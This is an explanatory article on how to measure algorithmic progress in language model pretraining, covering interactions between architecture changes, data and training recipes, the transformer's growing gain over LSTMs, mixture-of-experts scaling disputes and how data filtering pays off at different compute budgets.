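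The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues are also tiny. A transformer reaches their target loss with about 10^15 FLOP, a hundred billionth of the 10^26 FLOP legal threshold for frontier models. Magic reports that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. The scaling experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer is far greater at large scale.

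### Five improvements in 16 combinations

A factorial design measures interactions more directly because it tests improvements in many combinations. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small transformer with about 51 million active parameters (those it uses for any one token). Sengupta trained models with a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, using two random seeds for each. The seed determines the initial weights and which part of the data the model sees.

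| Change | Average effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of their parameters for each token | −0.098 |
| The Muon optimizer instead of AdamW | −0.051 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, in place of six of the eight attention layers | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| A gate on the output of the attention layers | +0.002 |

Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly add up, at least when measured in loss, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16. Still, six of the ten pairwise interactions were larger than the estimated margin for noise. The largest, between Muon and Gated DeltaNet, was 0.012. That is tiny compared with the gain from mixture-of-experts layers, but it means that Gated DeltaNet lowers the loss by only about 0.024 with Muon, half of the roughly 0.049 it achieves without it.

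This calculation leaves out interactions among three or more changes. Sengupta tested only 16 of the 32 combinations, so the results cannot separate the interaction between Muon and Gated DeltaNet from a joint effect of the other three changes. This problem, called aliasing, remains even if the same runs are repeated. However, *OmniOpt* (2026), a comparison of optimizers, gives independent evidence that Muon and Gated DeltaNet interact. The gains from two refinements to Muon largely added up on standard transformers. On Gated DeltaNet, each refinement still helped by itself, but their gains no longer added up.

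Added alone to the baseline model, the gate lowered the loss by 0.019, about as much as extra normalization did on average. Across the combinations, however, the gate had almost no average effect. One or more of the other changes may already provide what the gate provides, although Sengupta's design can't identify which. Researchers overestimate overlapping improvements when they add them one at a time to an old model. They also overestimate parts that depend on each other when they remove them one at a time from a new model.

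### Seven years of data and model recipes

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used a factorial grid to test two of the broad causes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text corpus. The recipes, which include the architecture, optimizer, initial weights and training settings, run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is much larger, and its makers selected useful text with a trained classifier.

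Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, with one run each. They also trained models at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, using at least three seeds. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models trained on different texts.

Patel and Han converted scores into compute by finding how much compute an improved system needs to match the reference system's score. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain and six years of better recipes gave 3.7×. They also fitted an additive model to the scores in the grid, and it explained 88% of the variance. They conclude that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent, so a better recipe does not need a particular corpus to be useful.

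If the gains were independent in compute as well, they would multiply. But Patel and Han's estimate for both together is much lower than the product:

| | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data alone | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Recipes alone | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Product of the two | 1.87× | 44× |
| Data and recipes together, as estimated | 1.57× | 15× |

The uncertainty interval for the joint rate is 1.49× to 1.65× a year, or 11× to 20× in total, so even the upper end is less than half of 44×.

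### How points can add while compute gains fall short

The two results can both be right if the curve relating score to compute bends. The following derivation uses invented scores and does not come from Patel and Han. Suppose that at every compute budget, a better recipe adds 4 points, better data adds 10, and both together add 14, so the two improvements do not interact when measured in points.

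| Compute | Old system | New recipe | New data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full budget | 40 | 44 | 50 | 54 |
| 1/4 | 36 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| 1/12 | 30 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| 1/20 | 26 | 30 | 36 | 40 |

The old system scores 40 with the full compute budget. The new recipe reaches 40 with a quarter of the compute, the new data with a twelfth, and both together with a twentieth. The separate gains are 4× and 12×, which multiply to 48×, but the joint gain is 20×.

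In general, let g(x) be the old system's score when the logarithm of its compute is x. The gain from an improvement worth p points then satisfies

g(x − ln CEG) = g(x) − p

ln CEG is the distance one must move down the old curve for the score to drop by p points. If the curve is a straight line, a 14-point drop takes the same distance as a 4-point drop plus a 10-point drop, so the gains multiply. In the table, the curve gets steeper as compute shrinks, so the last 4 points of the drop take a much smaller reduction in compute than the first 4. The joint gain is therefore smaller than the product of the separate gains.

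A bend in the curve of score against compute can explain Patel and Han's numbers only if it is strong. If recipes are worth 3.7×, data 12× and both together 15×, the old system's score must drop as much between 1/12 and 1/15 of the budget as it does between the full budget and 1/3.7. The curve would have to be about six times as steep in the lower range, per unit of log compute, or about two and a half times as steep if the joint gain were 20×, the upper end of the interval. But scores on multiple-choice questions level off near the random-guessing rate, so the curve should get flatter at very low compute, which would push the joint gain above the product. The bend therefore probably explains at most part of the gap between the joint gain and the product.

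Some of the rest may be real interaction, even with a figure of 88%, because a high percentage mainly means that the separate effects are large compared with the interaction. On the original test in the worked example of scale and post-training, an additive model explains 99% of the variance, yet post-training's share is 24% or 38% depending on whether it is credited before or after scale.

One run for each cell of the grid is not enough to tell how much of the remaining 12% is interaction and how much is chance. Patel and Han acknowledge that their scores are noisy and that extrapolation and imperfect tuning also limit their estimates. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes how an accidental difference in initialization can look like an interaction between architecture and data. Two architectures started from the same random seed, but 53 of their 140 shared tensors (arrays of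 parameters) had different initial values because the software drew the random numbers in a different order. After the researchers copied the initial values from one architecture to the other, the estimated interaction changed from −0.69 to +0.07, with an interval that included zero.

### What the shortfall does to the credit for data

Patel and Han's view that interactions are minor reasonably describes the test scores. Someone choosing a corpus for a small model could safely pick the best one without worrying much about the recipe. But their headline claim is about compute, and measured in compute, the joint gain is only a third of the product of the separate gains.

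The shortfall also makes data's share of the progress depend on which gain is credited first. Patel and Han do not specify which recipe they held fixed when they measured data, or which corpus they held fixed when they measured recipes. If they used the 2019 versions, crediting data first gives it 12× and leaves only 1.25× for recipes, since 12 × 1.25 = 15. Crediting recipes first gives them 3.7× and leaves about 4× for data. If they used the 2025 versions, the two splits are the same, but crediting recipes first produces the first split and crediting data first produces the second. Data contributes far more than recipes in the first split but only slightly more in the second. If the true joint gain is 11×, the low end of the interval, recipes are slightly ahead in the second split.

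Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They argue that its main contribution was to make larger amounts of compute usable, for example by keeping training stable as models grew. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models than for the small ones they trained. An efficiency factor measured at 10^19 FLOP does not reflect either effect.

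## Architectures and scaling recipes whose benefit grows with compute

The improvements that Patel and Han measured at 10^19 FLOP could produce larger or smaller gains at a different level of training compute. An improvement is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) changes with training compute. The best-studied example is the transformer, which replaced the LSTM as the standard architecture for language models after 2017.

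### How a difference in exponents becomes a growing gain

If developers divide each budget well between model size and data, loss falls roughly as a power of compute:

L − E = A · C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, so the left side is the part of the loss that training can still remove. The exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues set E at 1.9 and fitted the other two constants for three kinds of model:

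| | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer (close to the 2017 design) | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

An LSTM trained with compute C_L matches a modern transformer trained with C_T when

A_L · C_L^(−α_L) = A_T · C_T^(−α_T)

The CEG is C_L/C_T. Solving for it gives one formula in terms of the LSTM's budget and another in terms of the transformer's:

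LSTM's budget fixed: CEG = (A_L/A_T)^(1/α_T) · C_L^(1 − α_L/α_T)

transformer's budget fixed: CEG = (A_L/A_T)^(1/α_L) · C_T^(α_T/α_L − 1)

If the two exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero in both formulas and the CEG would be constant. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the CEG grows as about C^0.28 in the first formula and about C^0.39 in the second.

| Fixed budget (FLOP) | CEG if it is the LSTM's | CEG if it is the transformer's |
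|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7× | 15× |
| 10^18 | 26× | 91× |
| 10^20 | 93× | 540× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 360× | 3,600× |

The last row uses Gundlach and colleagues' figure for a typical 2023 budget. A transformer could match the loss of an LSTM trained on that budget with 1/360 of the compute, while an LSTM would need 3,600 times the budget to match a transformer trained on it. Both ratios are correct, but they compare the architectures at different losses. With this budget, the LSTM would reach a loss of about 3.2 and the transformer about 2.7, and the gap in compute is wider at the lower loss.

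These numbers are approximate because the published exponents have only three decimal places. With A fixed, rounding in the two exponents could put the 360 anywhere from about 220 to 610, and the 3,600 anywhere from about 1,600 to 8,200.

### The scaling experiments

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They fitted curves to the best losses at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a stricter threshold of 4.4. They estimate a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute.

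They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and added other improvements:

| Step | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance of parameters and data | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a step's log share is its fraction of that sum. The two scale-dependent steps together have a log share of 88%.

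Gundlach and colleagues formally define the CEG with the older method's budget fixed, but their extrapolation is consistent with fixing the newer method's budget instead. The first two steps, from the LSTM to a well-balanced Retro transformer, multiply to about 1,300×. For this change, the fitted constants give about 1,400× if the transformer's budget is fixed, but only about 230× if the LSTM's is. Using the formal definition would therefore have made the headline figure several times smaller.

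The extrapolation also extends far beyond the compute used in the experiments. The largest transformer tested took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND, and the 2023 budget is some 60,000 times larger. To test how much this matters, Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. If the altered curve keeps its measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485× to 35,860×. If A stays the same instead, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×, although this also changes the losses within the range they tested. The two scale-dependent steps account for most of the gain on a log scale in all these cases, so the 88% share is more robust than the 3,360× total.

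The LSTM's exponent is probably the least reliable number in the calculation. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning might give the LSTM a larger exponent, which would shrink the gain at high compute.

They treat the difference between the Retro and modern transformers as constant, since their exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, are close. But by the same formula, the modern transformer's advantage would grow as C^0.045, roughly doubling between 10^15 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

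### Kaplan's and Chinchilla's recipes

The second step in the table changes only how developers divide a budget between parameters and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, with parameters (N) growing as C^0.73 and data (D) as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, a recipe now known as Chinchilla after their model. Later researchers traced the discrepancy to the earlier study's small models, its omission of some parameters, and its use of the same warmup length (the initial period when the learning rate rises) for every model.

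Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the older recipe by assuming Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is correct. The recipes are almost equally good around 10^19 FLOP, where Kaplan's balance is nearly right. As compute grows, Kaplan's balance gives models too little data. The data term in their loss shrinks only as C^(−0.076), while the best achievable reducible loss shrinks as C^(−0.154). At large budgets, the CEG therefore grows as about C^0.51, since 1 − 0.076/0.154 is about 0.51. The full formula gives a CEG of 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about 18× at 10^24.

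This calculation concerns two recipes and does not measure historical progress. Gundlach and colleagues point out that nobody knows which recipe many developers were using.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

Suppose a developer trains a new model every year with the same algorithm but about 4.1 times as much compute, matching the growth in frontier compute. The transformer's CEG over the LSTM grows as about C^0.39, so the measured gain rises by about 70% a year (4.1^0.39 ≈ 1.7) even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues get 63% using their unrounded fits.

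Their example assumes that transformers with mixture-of-experts layers are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. The same series of models has a constant CEG of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers, so the growth rate is zero. Progress can therefore appear exponential or absent depending on the reference algorithm.

When the benefit of an improvement depends on compute scale, an estimate such as "algorithms improve threefold a year" is incomplete without a reference algorithm. If every improvement had the same compute-equivalent gain (CEG) at every compute scale, the choice of reference would change the size of the total gain but not its growth rate. A high rate measured against an old reference also does not guarantee that next year's algorithms will be any better than this year's.

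### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts at no more than 2× and treated it as constant. Forethought argues that the gain is larger and grows with compute, and that Gundlach and colleagues therefore understate the importance of scale-dependent improvements.

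Early evidence suggested that the benefit shrinks with scale. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts and fitted the formula

log L = a · log N + b · log M + c · log N · log M + d

N is the number of parameters that process each token, and M is the number of experts. The interaction term, with coefficient c, makes the benefit of more experts depend on model size, because the slope of log L with respect to log M is b + c · log N. For the best of three routing methods, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. With these values, the slope is negative for small models, so more experts reduce the loss, but it reaches zero when log N is 12, or about a trillion parameters (the more precise published figure is 937 billion). For the other two methods, the slope reaches zero at about 85 billion parameters.

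Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens and warned that the limit depends on this number. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the amount of data and reached the opposite conclusion. In their fitted law, the data term shrinks as D^(−0.147) for mixture-of-experts models and D^(−0.127) for dense ones. Mixture-of-experts models therefore need longer training to do well but benefit more from it. If models grow while the data stays fixed, all of them eventually become undertrained, which hurts mixture-of-experts models more. Whether their advantage grows or shrinks with model size thus depends on whether the data grows too.

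Krajewski and colleagues estimate that the best mixture-of-experts model at 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times the compute, and that this gain exceeds 40× beyond 10^25 FLOP. A gain that doubles while compute (C) increases 100,000-fold grows only as about C^0.06, much more slowly than the transformer's gain over the LSTM. The 40× figure is a distant extrapolation, because their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters and used only about one in 64 of them to process each token.

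Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found smaller gains than Krajewski and colleagues did, usually below 10× at the scales they tested. They attribute the difference partly to Krajewski and colleagues using the same training settings throughout and activating a smaller fraction of the experts. Tian and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size to each compute budget, since mixture-of-experts models work best with larger batches than dense models do. Their formula predicts a gain of over 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts. Their fitted constants imply that this model's gain grows roughly as C^0.1, where C is compute, or by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute.

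They tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token. The other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which took about seven times as much compute to train. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, and their average benchmark scores were 45.5 for the mixture-of-experts model and 44.0 for the dense one. Scores on some individual benchmarks differed much more. The mixture-of-experts model scored 51.8 on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, while the dense model scored 35.4. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the mixture-of-experts model scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0. The CEG of 7 therefore applies to the loss and the average score but not to every ability.

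The lower estimate of about 2× partly measures something different. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared models with equal compute and also equal total parameters, because idle experts still take up memory. At 2 billion parameters, the best mixture-of-experts model activated about 20% of them for each token. It beat a dense model with equal compute and came close to one with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a CEG of about 1.4. The mixture-of-experts model also needed 4.6 times as much training data, although repeating data reduced its performance only slightly.

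A gain below 2× is therefore plausible if memory is limited. If only training compute counts, as in the definition of the CEG, the evidence favours a gain well above 2× that grows slowly. Replacing 2× with 7× in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation would raise the total from 3,360× to about 11,800×, much closer to the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated from historical models. The log share of scale-dependent improvements would rise from 88% to about 97%. If the gain grows as C^0.06 to C^0.1, the models in the previous example would also improve by about 9–15% a year relative to dense transformers, rather than not at all.

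### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide improvements into compute-dependent advances, which help little or even do harm at small scale but help a lot at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. From published results, they estimate gains of 20–50× for the transformer and 7–11× for mixture-of-experts, which they class as compute-dependent, and about 1.7× each for rotary positional encoding and layer normalization, which they class as compute-independent.

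Some of these estimates are rough. The 11× for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the GPU hours for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways, including the type of GPU. The 50× for the transformer comes from comparing it with an ensemble of older translation models.

Sanderson and colleagues also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each:

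| Change | CEG, 50 million | CEG, 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks at fewer earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positional encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention (a faster implementation of attention) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

They conclude that the results support their classification, since the first two changes do better in the larger model and the others help in both. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes falls by almost half when the model doubles in size, so these changes also depend on scale, with a benefit that shrinks as the model grows. If the decline continued, they would add little to a frontier model.

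However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and because both models trained for the same number of steps, the larger one was further from the end of its useful training. The larger model's results are also inconsistent. Sparse attention (3.418) and multi-query attention (3.535) both reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.542), so by Sanderson and colleagues' definition both should have a CEG of at least 1, but the published values are below 1.

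In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, one of the paper's co-authors, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Josephson calls hardware and algorithms complements because large amounts of compute let researchers discover and verify algorithms that look useless in small experiments. Tom Davidson, who helped introduce the CEG, objects that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments are near frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects.

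### What happens to the split between compute and algorithms

The fitted curves for the LSTM and the modern transformer give a factorial grid for architecture and compute. The table shows the reducible loss in each case:

| | 10^18 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.47 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 1.83 | 0.78 |

An LSTM would need about 32 million times the original 10^18 FLOP to match the transformer at 10^22. This factor has three parts:

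10,000 × 91 × 36 ≈ 32 million

The 10,000 is the increase in actual compute, and the 91 is the transformer's gain at the original budget. The remaining factor of 36 appears only when the better architecture and the larger budget are combined. On a log scale, compute alone accounts for 53% of the total, architecture alone for 26%, and the interaction for 21%. Architecture's share is therefore 26% if it is credited before compute and 47% if it is credited after. An estimate of "algorithmic progress" includes the whole interaction if it is made at the frontier's current budget, and none of it if it is made at the old budget.

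Measured in loss, however, the transformer's lead over the LSTM shrinks from 0.64 at 10^18 FLOP to 0.56 at 10^22. Compute and architecture are therefore slightly redundant by this measure, and architecture's share is 38% if credited first and 33% if credited last. On these curves, the transformer does not fit Forethought's description of scale-dependent algorithms as those that lower the loss by more at larger budgets. Its CEG still grows because an LSTM requires so much more compute for each further reduction in loss.

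The same algorithmic advances produce smaller efficiency gains at smaller compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have increased efficiency by only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give for hardware. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, Forethought compares a gain of 21,400× when compute grows along its historical path with a gain of 155× when compute stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155× comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and a different constant budget would give a different rate.

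Scale-dependent improvements affect proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposal sets a maximum of 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would steadily weaken the limit. Forethought argues that if this rate depended on growing compute budgets, the limit would remain effective for longer than its designers expect. Holding back algorithms while compute keeps growing would be harder, because scale-dependent improvements become more obvious with larger budgets. Forethought is less sure what to expect from research at a constant but much higher level of compute, since past gains at small budgets may be a poor guide.

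## How the value of data changes with model size and compute

The transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows with compute. The effect of filtering training text can be less stable, since a filter that helps a small training run may harm a large one. Most public training corpora are selections from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, so much of the work of improving data is choosing which pages to leave out.

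### Quality, repetition and capacity

A filter scores each document and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. This raises the average quality of the text but shrinks the supply. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives the example of DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens drawn from a pool of 240 trillion. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, so its developer would have to go through DCLM-Baseline more than five times.

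Each full pass through the data is called an epoch. Later epochs add less, because the model has already learned much of what the text contains. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, model this decline with a half-life:

b_(k+1) = b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here b is the usefulness of a sample the first time the model sees it, b_(k+1) is its usefulness after k earlier viewings, and τ is the number of repetitions needed to halve its usefulness. Once the model has seen an excellent document enough times, a mediocre new one is more useful.

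Model size also matters, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that can represent only a fixed number of independent patterns. If the data contain more patterns than that, the model's extra error is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns it leaves out. Suppose good text contains two patterns with strengths 3 and 2, and poor text adds a third with strength 2.5. A model with room for two patterns fits the 3 and the 2.5, so the poor text displaces a useful pattern and adds an error of 2² = 4. A model with room for three fits them all, so the poor text does no harm.

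### An example with two budgets

Suppose a raw pool has 100 billion tokens and a filter keeps the best 10 billion. On the first pass a filtered token is worth three raw ones, and each further pass is worth half as much as the one before. The table gives the value of each training run in billions of new raw tokens:

| Tokens used in training | Raw pool | Filtered pool | Effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
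| 10 billion | 10 | 30 | 3× |
| 100 billion | 100 | 60 | 0.6× |

With the larger budget, the model trains on the filtered pool for ten epochs. Each epoch is worth half as much as the one before (30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on), for a total of about 60. The raw pool is large enough to last the whole run without repetition.

Suppose a developer moves from the small run on raw text to the large run on filtered text, and the value rises sixfold, from 10 to 60. If filtering is credited first, it contributes 3× and the larger budget 2×, so filtering's log share is 61%. If the budget is credited first, it contributes 10× and filtering 0.6×, so filtering's share is −29% and the budget's is 129%. Because filtering raises the value in the small run and lowers it in the large one, this is a crossover, and no change of unit can remove it.

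The decay in this example is deliberately fast. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that language models can train on the same text about four times before the returns diminish much. With slower decay, the reversal happens at a larger budget.

### When unfiltered data wins

Goyal and colleagues observed such a reversal in models that learn to match images with captions. They started with a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs and varied the number of samples used in training from 32 million to 640 million, counting repeats. They measured average accuracy on 18 visual tasks. At 32 million samples, keeping the top 10–20% of the pool worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. At 640 million, the order reversed.

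They also tested the filter behind LAION, a well-known image dataset, which keeps about 10% of the pool. The filtered data beat the unfiltered data by 7.5 points at 128 million samples but fell behind after about 450 million, when the model had seen each image-text pair around 35 times. Repetition can explain this reversal, since the model's size did not change. The crossing point may be different for larger pools, because these models learn by comparing pairs with one another, and a pool ten times as large offers a hundred times as many comparisons.

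Mohri and colleagues studied text, and varied model size too. They wanted to know the best performance a dataset allows if compute is no constraint. Since they could not afford to train on all of Common Crawl, they drew random samples from it, beginning with one of 670 million tokens, and applied five filters:

| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Stop words (requires at least two very common English words) | 50.4% |
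| Repetition (removes documents that repeat themselves) | 45.3% |
| English (removes other languages) | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (all of the above and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The researchers trained dense transformers with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they tuned the length of training and the weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that makes repeating data less harmful. They mainly measured average loss on three fixed collections: C4 (filtered web pages), FineWeb-Edu (educational pages) and Cosmopedia (synthetic text). All three are cleaner than the raw web, so testing on them is unlikely to have favoured the unfiltered pool.

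In models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered pool eventually beat all five filtered versions. In the 15-million-parameter model, it showed no sign of overtaking the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 epochs of the pool. The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, was at a disadvantage because it kept only 2.1% of the pool, or 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues gave it 100 million tokens instead, and the unfiltered pool still won.

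The larger the pool, the longer the unfiltered text took to overtake RefinedWeb. For a model with a billion parameters, the crossing points were roughly these:

| Unfiltered pool | Epochs needed | Tokens used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion |

Larger models needed fewer epochs. A model with 80 million parameters had a crossing point for the smallest pool but none for the largest.

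Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four epochs. Both put the crossing point near 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for current frontier pretraining and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. The agreement between the two calculations is limited support for this figure, because they describe very different models. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the first model has about 17 trillion parameters and goes through the pool 42 times, while the second has about 170 trillion parameters. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size. Still, it suggests that some filtering will remain worthwhile at any compute budget developers can reach soon.

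Large models tolerated even worse text than the raw web. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within additional documents and mixed this text into the original pool, in amounts up to eight times the pool's size. After about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with every mixture except the most extreme one than with the pool alone. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together. Convincing falsehoods would probably do more damage, but they found few in a small check. For astronomy questions from the MMLU test, they found an average of 2.03 documents that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it.

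The experiments leave out mixture-of-experts models, synthetic training data and post-training, all of which are common at the frontier. They also don't use different data at different stages of training, which could capture some of the benefits of both quality and quantity.

### Rankings that hold at larger scale

Developers usually choose data by training small models on each candidate corpus, which makes sense only if the ranking holds at larger scale. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 corpora and 14 model sizes from 4 million to a billion parameters. In about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that gave better benchmark scores at 150 million parameters also did so at a billion, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

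That leaves about 60 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order. Some are probably real crossovers, but others are noise, since the standard deviation between random seeds for the same corpus at the largest size could reach 2 points. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that rankings change more often when scores are close or benchmarks are noisy. Each DataDecide model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, and none used more than about 100 billion tokens. A corpus with trillions of tokens never ran out, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when strict filtering forces heavy repetition.

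Dataset rankings can also change at the same scale. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a model with 125 million parameters to compare DCLM with a version that had fewer duplicates. DCLM was better at one learning rate, but the other version was better at a slightly higher one. Because the measured value of data depended on the training recipe, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should tune the recipe for each corpus before comparing results, as developers do before a large run.

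Because this takes a lot of compute, they propose training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. At such a low rate, the first updates mainly reflect how well the training text matches the test text, and complications from larger steps matter less. The resulting ranking of 23 data recipes correlated at above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned models with a billion parameters. This is good evidence that rankings can be stable, but only up to that size and for loss on one validation set.

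*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) covers larger compute budgets. It presents BETR, a method that selects web documents resembling benchmark questions, and compares it with other filters using more than 500 models. BETR's advantage held from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. Overall, matching its performance would take 2.1 times as much compute with DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 times as much with unfiltered data. However, the best share of text to keep grew with compute, from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to an estimated 30% at 10^23 FLOP. No text was repeated in training, so larger models seem to benefit from more varied data even before data runs short.

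*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for repeating good data. The paper compares RefinedWeb with DCLM-Baseline, a subset one-tenth its size. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of RefinedWeb at several compute budgets, provided that the weight decay was increased. A model with 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.489 on 22 tasks after ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline with the default weight decay. Doubling the weight decay raised the score to 0.523, compared with 0.550 for one epoch of entirely new DCLM-Baseline text.

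This is compatible with the results of Mohri and colleagues, who also repeated the larger pool. Their billion-parameter model needed about ten epochs of the 10-billion-token pool before unfiltered text gave better results, whereas Fang and colleagues stopped at one epoch of RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues also expect repeating RefinedWeb a few times to work better than repeating DCLM-Baseline many times if data become much scarcer than compute.

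A stable ranking is enough to choose a corpus, but attributing a capability gain to data also requires knowing how much better that corpus is. One corpus can remain better than another at every compute budget while its compute-equivalent gain falls from 10 to 1.1.

### Losses on different corpora are not comparable

Researchers can compare two architectures by training both on the same text and measuring their losses, but they cannot compare two corpora by training loss, because predictable text gives a low loss whether or not it is good for training. They can instead train a model on each corpus and measure both models' losses on a third text, but this favours whichever corpus is more similar to that text. Benchmarks have the same bias and are often too hard for small models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that accuracy at small scale can be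 close to chance, and that loss on generic text predicts later performance poorly.

A filter can even improve a model's benchmark scores while worsening its loss. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) filtered web pages using classifiers, each trained to recognise text like that in a small high-quality collection. Stricter filtering generally improved the accuracy of models with 350 million parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for two of the collections, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages were worse at predicting the high-quality text itself than models trained on unfiltered pages. The classifiers gave higher scores to documents that looked unlike ordinary web pages, and these happened to resemble benchmarks more than the rest of the high-quality text did.

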